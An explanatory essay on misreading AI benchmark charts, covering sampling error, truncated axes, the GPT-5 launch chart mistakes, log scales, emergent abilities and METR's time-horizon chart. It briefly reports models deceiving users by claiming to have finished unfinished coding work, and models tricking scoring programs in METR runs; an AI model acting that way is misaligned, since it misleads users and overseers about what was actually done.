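Even if two models took the same test under identical settings, one might have scored higher because the questions happened to suit it. A score of p = 75% on n = 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, using the same formula as for the accounting test, √(p(1 − p)/n).

One model's lead over another is more uncertain than either score, because both scores have errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.9² + 1.9²), or about 2.7 points. Two equally good models would then differ by 2 points or more nearly half the time.

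How far a question-by-question comparison narrows this depends on how often the models disagree, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the lead. If only the first model is right on a questions and only the second is right on b, the lead is (a − b)/n and its standard error is about √(a + b)/n. On a 500-question test, a 2-point lead means that a is 10 more than b:

| Questions only one model got right | Split | Standard error of the lead | Lead divided by standard error |
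|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | 99 to 89 | 2.7 points | 0.7 |
| 100 | 55 to 45 | 2.0 points | 1.0 |
| 40 | 25 to 15 | 1.3 points | 1.6 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.9 points | 2.2 |

The first row is roughly what one would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, and there comparing them question by question doesn't help. In the last row, the models fail on nearly the same questions, and the lead exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. A chart would show the same two bars, at 76% and 74%, for every row. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs each model's result on each question, or at least the number of questions on which they differed.

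Scores on small tests can have very large errors. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so a score of 86.6% has a standard error of about 6 points. Grok 3's advertised lead over o3-mini-high was two questions. Epoch AI reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, plus or minus 6 points, on 48 problems from the hardest part of FrontierMath. It had also marked three of those problems wrong because of technical failures, which could have lowered the score by 6 points.

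A bigger test reduces sampling error but not the differences caused by settings. MMLU has about 15,000 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 points, but Google raised Gemini's score by 6.3 points by changing the prompting method.

### Truncated axes

The way a chart is drawn can also exaggerate a lead. People read a bar chart by comparing the lengths of the bars, which are proportional to the scores only if the axis starts at zero. Suppose two models score 72% and 75%. On an axis that starts at 70%, their bars are 2 and 5 units long, so the second bar is two and a half times as long as the first, although its score is only about 4% higher.

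Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on graphics, proposed a measure of this distortion called the lie factor. It is the percentage change shown in the graphic divided by the percentage change in the data, so a faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. Here the bar grows by 150% and the score by 4.2%, so the lie factor is 36.

For two bars on a truncated axis, the lie factor simplifies to x/(x − a), where x is the lower score and a is the start of the axis. For the same two scores, an axis that starts at 50 gives a lie factor of 3.3, and one that starts at 71 gives 72. The lie factor doesn't depend on the higher score, so the axis exaggerates a tiny lead and a large one by the same factor.

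Chart makers do have a reason to cut the axis, since bars of 72 and 75 look almost equal on a full scale, and a 3-point gain may matter to someone choosing a model. Using dots instead of bars would solve much of the problem, because readers judge dots by position rather than length. Error bars would also help, by showing readers that the chart is magnifying a difference that might be noise. If each model had answered 500 questions, the 95% interval for the lower score would run from about 68% to 76%, so its bottom end would fall below the start of the axis. EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) lists truncated axes and missing error bars among the common faults of launch charts, and mentions criticism of Anthropic for leaving out error bars when it announced Claude Opus 4.1.

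### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI's livestream for GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 included two charts with much cruder mistakes. FlowingData describes the first, the SWE-bench Verified chart. The bar for GPT-5 without thinking, at 52.8%, was taller than the bar for o3, at 69.1%. The bar for o3 was exactly as tall as the one for GPT-4o, an older model that scored 30.8%. The lie factor between o3 and GPT-4o is zero, because the chart shows no difference between scores that are 38.3 points apart. Between o3 and GPT-5 without thinking, it is negative, because the lower score has the taller bar.

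The second chart showed how often the models deceived users about coding tasks, for example by claiming to have finished work they hadn't done. GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% and o3's was labeled 47.4%, yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall. This time the error was in GPT-5's label, which OpenAI corrected to 16.5%. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* points out that the corrected rate fits the bars in the video. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document from the same day, lists matching rates of 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for o3.

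Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* reports that OpenAI apologized for an "unintentional chart crime". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that one slide had the wrong bars and another had the wrong numbers, and that people had been "working late and were very tired". His explanation is plausible. The wrong bars made GPT-5 look better, but the wrong numbers gave it a deception rate three times too high, which nobody trying to promote the model would have done on purpose.

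Anyone who compared the labels with the bars could see that both charts were wrong, and people noticed at once. Kellogg posted the first chart on launch day and mentioned that OpenAI had already fixed it. But viewers of the second chart needed the system card or OpenAI's correction to know whether the bar or the number was right.

The scores in the corrected coding chart still depended on two choices that the bars didn't show. OpenAI had left out 23 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because their solutions didn't reliably pass on its computers. It had also given GPT-5 an extra prompt to check its solutions thoroughly, and said the prompt "did not benefit o3". OpenAI used the same 477 tasks for all its models, so the omission doesn't bias the comparison between GPT-5 and o3. It matters more for the comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5% to GPT-5's 74.9%. PC Gamer reports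 that some observers, including Elon Musk, wondered whether OpenAI had dropped a few inconvenient tasks to get ahead.

OpenAI named all 23 tasks it left out, so outsiders could check them, and its technical reason for omitting them may well be true. But the omission could have changed GPT-5's score by more than its lead over Claude. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477 tasks it was tested on. On the full 500, it would have scored between about 71% and 76%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved. It needed to solve 16 of them to stay ahead of Claude.

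## What the vertical axis measures and how its scale changes the picture

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a chart's vertical axis even when every score is right and plotted correctly. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a model solved. A model that solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems is probably better at mathematics than one that solves 40%, so the percentage is good enough for ranking models. But percentage points don't measure ability in equal steps, so a rise from 40% to 50% may take a much larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 80% to 90%.

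### What a percentage depends on

How far the score moves depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers picked. Suppose that mathematics problems come in five levels of difficulty and that the best model masters one more level every year. Three designers each write a benchmark of 100 problems:

| Problems in the benchmark | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
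| 20 at every level | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 60 at level 3, 10 at each other level | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 60 at level 1, 10 at each other level | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

All three benchmarks rank the models in the same order, but only the evenly spread one gives a straight line. The benchmark full of medium problems shows a breakthrough in year 3, and the one full of easy problems shows a strong start followed by slow gains. Depending on the benchmark, AI is a tenth of the way to a perfect score after one year or more than halfway there.

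Real models don't master problems in strict order of difficulty, so even ranking them by score can be wrong. A model may be better at mathematics and still score lower because of an incidental weakness, such as misreading the required answer format.

Sudden jumps are just as hard to interpret. On a benchmark of 300 math problems, a 20-point jump means the new model solved 60 more of them. Its developer may have found a way to make models better at math in general, or the model may have learned one technique that all 60 problems needed. A reader can only tell which by looking at the problems.

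Averaging many benchmarks helps if they distort progress in different ways, but they may share the same distortion. People tend to write new benchmarks when the old ones no longer separate the leading models, so the tasks in the new ones may all cluster around the same level of difficulty. Twenty benchmarks whose progress curves show the same bend can therefore be much weaker evidence than twenty independent measurements.

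### Scales with better units

Some measurements have units that mean something outside the benchmark, such as dollars earned or hours saved. If an AI agent earns $200 in a month and its predecessor earned $100, it earned twice as much, no matter who designed the test. That doesn't make it twice as capable, because the next $100 may be far easier or harder to earn. The length of task that a model can complete also has a natural unit, time, but equal distances on that axis may not be equally hard to cover.

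Elo ratings, which are used in chess, have an advantage over a percentage of tasks solved because their unit has a fixed meaning. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. But the rating only measures whatever decides the games. On Chatbot Arena, users' preferences decide them, so a company can gain points by making its model more pleasant to talk to.

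A third exception is a benchmark whose designers draw a representative sample of real work. If they pick tasks at random from what accountants do, a model that scores 50% can do about half of those tasks, so "halfway there" has a clear meaning. It is still hard to predict from the score how long it will be before models can do the other half, because the remaining tasks are probably harder. The designers also have to decide whether to count tasks, hours or wages, because a model that can do half of an accountant's tasks might save only a fifth of the hours.

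All of these scales measure a model's ability better than an arbitrary collection of tasks does, but none of them shows on its own whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

### A steady pace that looks like a curve

Suppose that a model's ability rises by one unit a year, from −3 to 3, and that at zero it solves half the tasks on a benchmark. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns an ability of x into a score of p. Epoch AI's capability estimates use the same S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores.

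| Year | Ability | Score | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

An analyst who draws a chart in year 4 sees gains of 7, 15 and 23 points and may conclude that AI is accelerating. Another who charts years 4 to 7 sees gains of 23, 15 and 7 points and may conclude that AI is reaching a plateau. The model improved at the same underlying pace throughout, but its gains varied because most of the benchmark's tasks are of middling difficulty. It began solving many tasks as it passed through the middle of the difficulty range and few at either end.

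The log-odds transformation, ln(p/(1 − p)), recovers the straight line. A score of 27%, for example, becomes ln(27/73), or −1.0. The seven scores become −2.9, −2.0, −1.0, 0, 1.0, 2.0 and 2.9. The first and last differ slightly from −3 and 3 only because the table rounds the scores. On this scale, a rise from 95% to 98% is nearly as large as a rise from 27% to 50%.

The log-odds scale works perfectly here because the logistic function produced the scores. For a real benchmark, nobody knows the right curve. On the benchmark with 60 problems at level 3, the model also improved at a steady pace, and its first four scores were 10%, 20%, 80% and 90%. The log-odds of those scores rise by 0.8, 2.8 and 0.8, so there is still a false breakthrough between the second and third scores.

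The formula also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing scores about 25%, and faulty questions lower the maximum score. On the accounting test from the beginning, the last three record scores were 62%, 80% and 88%, so the gains in log-odds shrank from 0.90 to 0.61. But if the answer key has 30 mistakes, the maximum is 370 questions rather than 400, and the gains become 1.15 and 1.12, which are almost the same.

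That doesn't prove progress was steady, because the log-odds of very high scores are very uncertain. For a score of p on n questions, their standard error is 1/√(np(1 − p)). On 400 questions, that is 0.10 at a score of 50% and 0.23 at 95%. The gain of 1.12 could easily have been 0.6 or 1.7. Log-odds are most useful as a second defensible scale. If a speed-up or plateau appears only in the percentages, the chart maker shouldn't put it in the title.

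### One doubling series on two scales

For quantities without a ceiling, the usual choice is between a linear and a log scale. Suppose the longest program that AI can write without a mistake doubles every year, from 100 lines in 2020 to 6,400 in 2026. On a chart 60 millimetres tall, the points have these heights:

| Year | Lines of code | Linear scale, 0 to 6,400 | Log scale, 100 to 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
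| 2020 | 100 | 0.9 mm | 0 mm |
| 2021 | 200 | 1.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 2022 | 400 | 3.8 mm | 20 mm |
| 2023 | 800 | 7.5 mm | 30 mm |
| 2024 | 1,600 | 15 mm | 40 mm |
| 2025 | 3,200 | 30 mm | 50 mm |
| 2026 | 6,400 | 60 mm | 60 mm |

On the linear scale, the point where the line seems to take off depends only on where the chart ends. Here the line looks almost flat until 2023 and then rises steeply. If someone had drawn the chart in 2023, with an axis up to 800, the line would have seemed to take off around 2021.

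The log scale shows that the growth rate never changed, but readers can easily miss the amounts. AI gained 100 lines in the first year and 3,200 in the last, and both gains are 10 millimetres tall. The slope also depends on where the chart maker starts the scale, which is a choice because a log scale has no zero. If it started at 1 line instead of 100, the 2020 point would be about halfway up the chart and the slope would be about half as steep.

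A linear scale can also hide a slowdown. Suppose AI had reached only 4,800 lines in 2026, so that growth fell from 100% a year to 50%. On the linear scale, the line would rise by 15 millimetres in both 2025 and 2026, which looks steady. On the log scale, it would rise by 10 millimetres in 2025 and about 6 in 2026.

A log scale suits questions about the growth rate, such as whether the doubling time has changed. For example, a log scale makes it easy to see that Canada's COVID-19 cases grew tenfold in just over a week in March 2020 (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*). A linear scale suits questions about amounts, such as how many more lines of code people will have to review next year.

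### Log scales on the horizontal axis

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME problems, one against the computing power used in training and the other against the computing power used to answer. *Scaling inference* notes that both charts had a log scale on the horizontal axis, and that accuracy rose at a constant rate along it. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the first kind of computing teaches the model better ways to reason, and the second lets it think for longer.

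A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis means that each equal gain costs many times more than the one before. Suppose a model's accuracy rises by 20 points each time spending on computing goes up tenfold, starting from 20% at $1 per question. It will score 40% at $10, 60% at $100 and 80% at $1,000. Going from 20% to 40% costs an extra $9 per question, and going from 60% to 80% costs an extra $900. On a linear axis running to $1,000, the first three points would all sit in the leftmost tenth of the chart.

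Ord criticised these charts in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). He argues that a log scale on the vertical axis makes exponential progress look merely steady, while one on the horizontal axis makes diminishing returns look like healthy progress. He adds that exponentially rising costs are typical of brute force. When other researchers ran models up to thousands of times on the same problems and kept the best answer, their results also formed a fairly straight line between about 20% and 80% on a log horizontal axis. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but points out that nobody could tell from OpenAI's charts because the horizontal axis had no numbers.

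Ord is right about the cost of a single model's answers. Whether the returns are disappointing over time depends on how the budget changes. If companies can afford ten times as much computing every two years, the model in the example gains 20 points every two years, which is steady progress. A log horizontal axis is reasonable for showing progress over time, as long as readers can see how many times the computing multiplies at each step.

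The problem is bigger when the models on the chart used very different amounts of computing. OpenAI's o1 scored up to 32% on the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-1, and the preview of o3 scored up to 88% three months later. But according to Ord, the most expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much computing as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per task, for puzzles that an untrained person would solve for $3. He estimated that the cost of a given result falls by a factor of about 4 a year, so a factor of 1,000 represents about five years of progress, rather than the three months between the two models.

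The comparison is useful, but Ord acknowledges that the five-year estimate is very uncertain. If costs fell tenfold a year, the estimate would be three years. The starting price was also uncertain. In April 2025, Ord (2025) reported that the estimate for the low-compute version of o3 had risen from $20 to $200 per task, and presumed that the high-compute version had risen from $3,000 to $30,000. At his rate of decline, a tenfold higher starting price would add between one and two years. A reply to Ord, *distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, suggests that models improved during 2025 mostly by performing better at a given cost, although some gains, such as gold-medal results at the mathematics olympiad, probably depended on much more computing.

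A fair comparison requires testing the old and new models over overlapping ranges of cost. Ord also asks for lines for brute force and human experts. A new model whose line is steeper, or levels off at a higher score, has improved in a way that spending more on the old model can't easily match.

A log horizontal axis can also make steady growth look explosive. In Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023), the economist Gary Smith gave the example of a model whose percentage accuracy is Y = 25 + 0.3X, where X is its size. On an ordinary chart this is a straight line. At sizes of 1, 10 and 100, the accuracy is 25.3%, 28% and 55%, so with size on a log scale, the line is almost flat and then rises steeply. Smith was criticizing charts that seemed to show large language models suddenly acquiring new abilities once they passed a certain size.

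Smith concludes that, in his example, the large models' accuracy could be predicted perfectly from the small models' accuracy, but that is true only if the scores contain no noise. Accuracy rises by 2.7 points between sizes 1 and 10, and on a test of 400 questions the standard error of that difference is about 3 points. An analyst with only the small models couldn't be sure that accuracy was rising at all. Smith doesn't claim that his formula is the right one, and it can't hold beyond a size of 250, where it reaches 100%. But he shows that a sharp bend on a log axis is not enough to establish a threshold.

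### All-or-nothing scoring

Scoring rules can create sharp bends too. Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a task has ten steps, each with the same independent chance of being right, and one slip ruins the answer, then the score is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power. Here are five successive models:

| Accuracy per step | Ten-step tasks | Hundred-step tasks |
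|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A chart of accuracy per step shows progress slowing, from gains of 10 points to less than 1. On ten-step tasks, the same models make large, fairly even gains until they approach the ceiling. On hundred-step tasks, three models in a row seem useless, and then the scores leap to 37% and 90%.

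This calculation is too pessimistic for an AI model that corrects its own mistakes, and it doesn't fit tasks where one step is much harder than the rest. But a similar idea may explain why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises a model by Ord in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person.

In 2022, researchers from Google, Stanford and elsewhere defined emergent abilities as those that are absent in small language models but present in large ones, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models' results. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the apparent jumps come from how answers are scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer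 right with a probability of about p^L. So p can rise smoothly with model size while a score that counts only fully correct answers stays near zero and then jumps.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, the ability to do the longer sums seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens one would have to change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly with size. Adding more test questions also showed that even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance. A smaller test can miss this, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

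Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks on which others had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules: exact match, and whether the model's top choice on a multiple-choice question was right. That share would be unremarkable if nearly all the tasks used those two rules, so a better test is to keep the task and change the rule. When the researchers did this for Google's LaMDA models, using a score that gives partial credit for the probability the model placed on the right option, the jumps disappeared.

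*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the jumps disappear under other metrics, and finds that they remain on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps, which divides the total rise by the typical step between neighbouring models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent even though the last step is 70 points. Four evenly spaced scores would give 3. The survey is right that the cutoff is too strict if it misses a 70-point jump.

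Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, changed the horizontal axis instead. They trained more than 30 language models and plotted test results against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, the models scored about 25%, the same as guessing, until the loss fell to around 2.2, then began to improve. The same bend appeared when the researchers plotted the probability that the models gave to the right option, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it. Results climbed gradually after the bend, which therefore marks the point where improvement starts rather than a sudden leap to competence.

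There is also some evidence of real leaps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump survives a change of metric, prompt or subset of the data.

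Schaeffer and colleagues make a strong case that a jump in the score isn't good evidence of a jump inside the model. The jump may still be important and hard to predict. Jason Wei argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that such abilities are hard to predict from smaller models. All-or-nothing scoring is also the right choice for some purposes, such as preparing a tax return, where one wrong figure makes the whole return wrong. Partial-credit scores can provide early warning of an ability, but a forecaster has to know in advance which one to watch.

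### How people read log scales

Experiments show that the choice between a linear and a log scale affects what people understand from a chart. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of the country's total COVID-19 deaths up to April 18, 2020, randomly assigning each person a linear or log scale. They then asked whether deaths had risen more between March 31 and April 6 or between April 6 and April 12. They report in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020) that 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the log group.

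The log group did worse than if they had picked one of the two weeks at random. The curve was flattening, and many people probably took that to mean fewer new deaths. On a similar question about an invented infection, the published regression implies that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the log group were right, yet both groups were about equally confident.

The researchers also asked both groups to predict total deaths one week later. Both overestimated the actual number, which was 54,256. The linear group predicted 63,429 on average, and the log group predicted 71,250.

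Romano and colleagues report that the scale also changed people's attitudes, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In a simple comparison, the two groups did not differ significantly in their support for closing businesses, preferred reopening date, willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to pay for masks. Significant differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other variables, including how well people had understood the charts. But the scale itself had affected their understanding, so adjusting for it can create a difference that the scale didn't cause. The linear group was somewhat more worried about the health crisis, though this difference was only marginally significant without the adjustments.

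This makes it less surprising that Sevi and colleagues found no effect on attitudes. They surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020, showing one group a linear chart, another a log chart and a third no chart. The groups hardly differed in how strongly they supported staying at home or in when they expected to return to work. But 54% of the respondents gave the highest possible support, which left little room for a chart to increase it, and many had probably seen similar charts already. The researchers asked about attitudes, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that people misread log scales. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, however, reports that log charts made people both less concerned about COVID-19 and worse at predicting its growth.

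Some experiments have found that log scales help people make predictions. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. People generally guessed too low, especially when they saw a linear scale that ran far above the data. With a log scale, guesses were more accurate overall, and close to correct for the slowest of the five epidemics, which grew by 31% a day on average.

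*Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) compared linear and log scales in an experiment with 95 students in Lithuania. When the students read a value off the chart, 86% got it right on the linear scale and 42% on the log scale. When they predicted which of two countries' growth a third country would follow, 60% were right with the linear scale and 96% with the log scale. The study concludes that linear scales are better for describing data and log scales for predicting exponential growth.

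That explains most of the conflicting results, but not Romano's, where the log group was also worse at predicting. This is probably because US deaths were no longer growing exponentially by mid-April, so people couldn't just extend a straight line. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) also found slight advantages for each scale, depending on how strongly the data curved.

Experts also have trouble with log scales. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses. By the researchers' overall measure, 93% of respondents interpreted the graphs correctly when both axes were linear, compared with 56% when both were logarithmic. Menge writes in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!* that people's confidence with logarithms was unrelated to their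 understanding. A journal had rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee misread its log axes.

These experiments mostly used examples from epidemics and ecology, but reading AI charts involves the same tasks. A common mistake is to read a log scale as if it were linear. The point halfway between the marks for 1 hour and 10 hours on a log scale is about 3.2 hours, but a reader who makes this mistake will say 5.5. Many of the Lithuanian students did this, choosing 500 for a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 when the best of the offered answers was 300.

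A short explanation of the log scale can help. After two slides about it, the share of computer science students who read that value correctly rose from 35% to 89%, but the share of language students rose only from 50% to 58%. Extra tick marks may help less. Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka (2025), in *An extended logarithmic visualization improves forecasting accuracy for exponentially growing numbers*, found that people looked at the minor tick marks but still struggled to turn a position into a number. Their forecasts improved when the researchers moved the vertical axis to the right and extended the horizontal axis to the date of the forecast.

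Chart makers can also describe the growth in words. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found that people underestimate exponential growth much less when they see a doubling time instead of a growth rate. "Doubles every seven months" is therefore a better caption than the equivalent "grows 10.4% a month".

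## The METR time-horizon chart and what people read into it

The best-known chart of AI progress measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in March 2025. Each point shows a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of around a second. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours.

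METR turns test results into hours through several steps of measurement and estimation, and people who share the chart often leave out what those steps imply.

### From test results to hours

METR starts with a set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the chart it used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result.

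METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts only. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, slightly less than the ordinary average of 2.3, because very slow attempts count for less. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

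METR runs each model six times on every task, using software that lets the model work in steps and use tools. Reviewers look for runs where the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore them if necessary.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from human time:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and the left side is the log-odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and the log-odds fall by β each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is the t at which log₂(t) = α/β. At an 80% chance the log-odds are ln(4), or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter, at log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β.

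Finally, METR plots the horizons on a log scale against the models' release dates. METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

### What GPT-5's point means

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. The curve has two parameters, so these two points determine it. Going from 25 minutes to 2 hours and 17 minutes takes 2.45 doublings and lowers the log-odds of success by 1.39, so β is about 0.57. This means the odds of success fall by about 43% each time task length doubles.

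| Human time | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Along the curve, the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 should complete about six in seven tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and about a quarter of those that take a full working day. The horizon is one point on this curve, and the success rate doesn't drop suddenly there.

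A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks may consistently succeed on some of them and consistently fail on others. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result, compared with about 60% if each run had been an independent draw from the fitted curve. GPT-5 will therefore often fail again on a task it has already failed.

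### Common misreadings

The hours in a time horizon describe how hard the tasks are for people, though many people take them to be the length of time that an AI model can work alone. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so GPT-5 might need only half an hour for a two-hour task. A model also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work.

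An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do anybody's job for a day. METR gives three reasons. The tasks come mainly from three technical fields. The people METR timed had never seen the projects before, so they took about as long as a new hire or a freelancer would, and someone who already knew the code would be faster. And most jobs involve working with other people towards goals that no program can score.

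The horizon is also weak evidence of what AI can do reliably. Thomas Kwa, one of the chart's main creators, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute, but METR's data can't support that calculation. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse, almost error-free tasks at each length. He also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate. A model that needs help half as often may need more help each time, because its remaining failures are more complicated.

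In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss argues that even the 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. That may overstate the error, since Nguyen and Fithian did model this variation and, for the strongest models, got nearly the same success curves as a method close to METR's. Moss also finds that the correction would change forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole line without changing its slope.

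Readers may also expect more precision than the chart has. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, but he sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous record. GPT-5's horizon was 25% longer than that of the previous leader, Grok 4.

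METR doesn't test every model. In spring 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. METR asks readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

### How the caveats get lost

Opus 4.5's point on the chart marks a 50% success rate on automatically scored software tasks. Task length is the time people new to the project need, and the point has a wide confidence interval. A headline or social media post is too short to explain all of this.

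In February 2026, *MIT Technology Review* called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, quotes that description and gives examples of how people have interpreted the chart. Optimists have used it to claim that AI will soon be able to do most of what a skilled person can, and people worried about AI safety have used it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Some chief executives have changed their companies' strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely a catastrophe is.

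Almost as soon as METR published its chart of software tasks, people began to treat it as a chart of tasks in general. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, acknowledged that the paper makes no such general claim, but complained that social media posts did. None of the posts he had seen mentioned that a trend in software might not hold elsewhere.

News reports tend to simplify what the chart measures. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that, according to METR, AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling refers to how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as good as one with a two-hour horizon in any other sense.

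Even specialists leave out the 50% success rate when they describe the time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", although the same page later outlines METR's method. By that description, GPT-5's horizon would be far longer than 2 hours and 17 minutes, since its curve predicts that it completes a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Readers who see only that description are likely to think the model always succeeds at tasks shorter than its horizon, which makes it seem much more reliable than it is.

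### Are the tasks realistic?

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026) that METR's tasks are unrealistic and its human testers are a small, unrepresentative group.

METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. In its original paper, it found that AI agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Kwa's note adds that METR tends to write tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within one or two years, which could bias the selection. Another problem is that AI companies improve their models by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, so they could train on any task that METR can score automatically.

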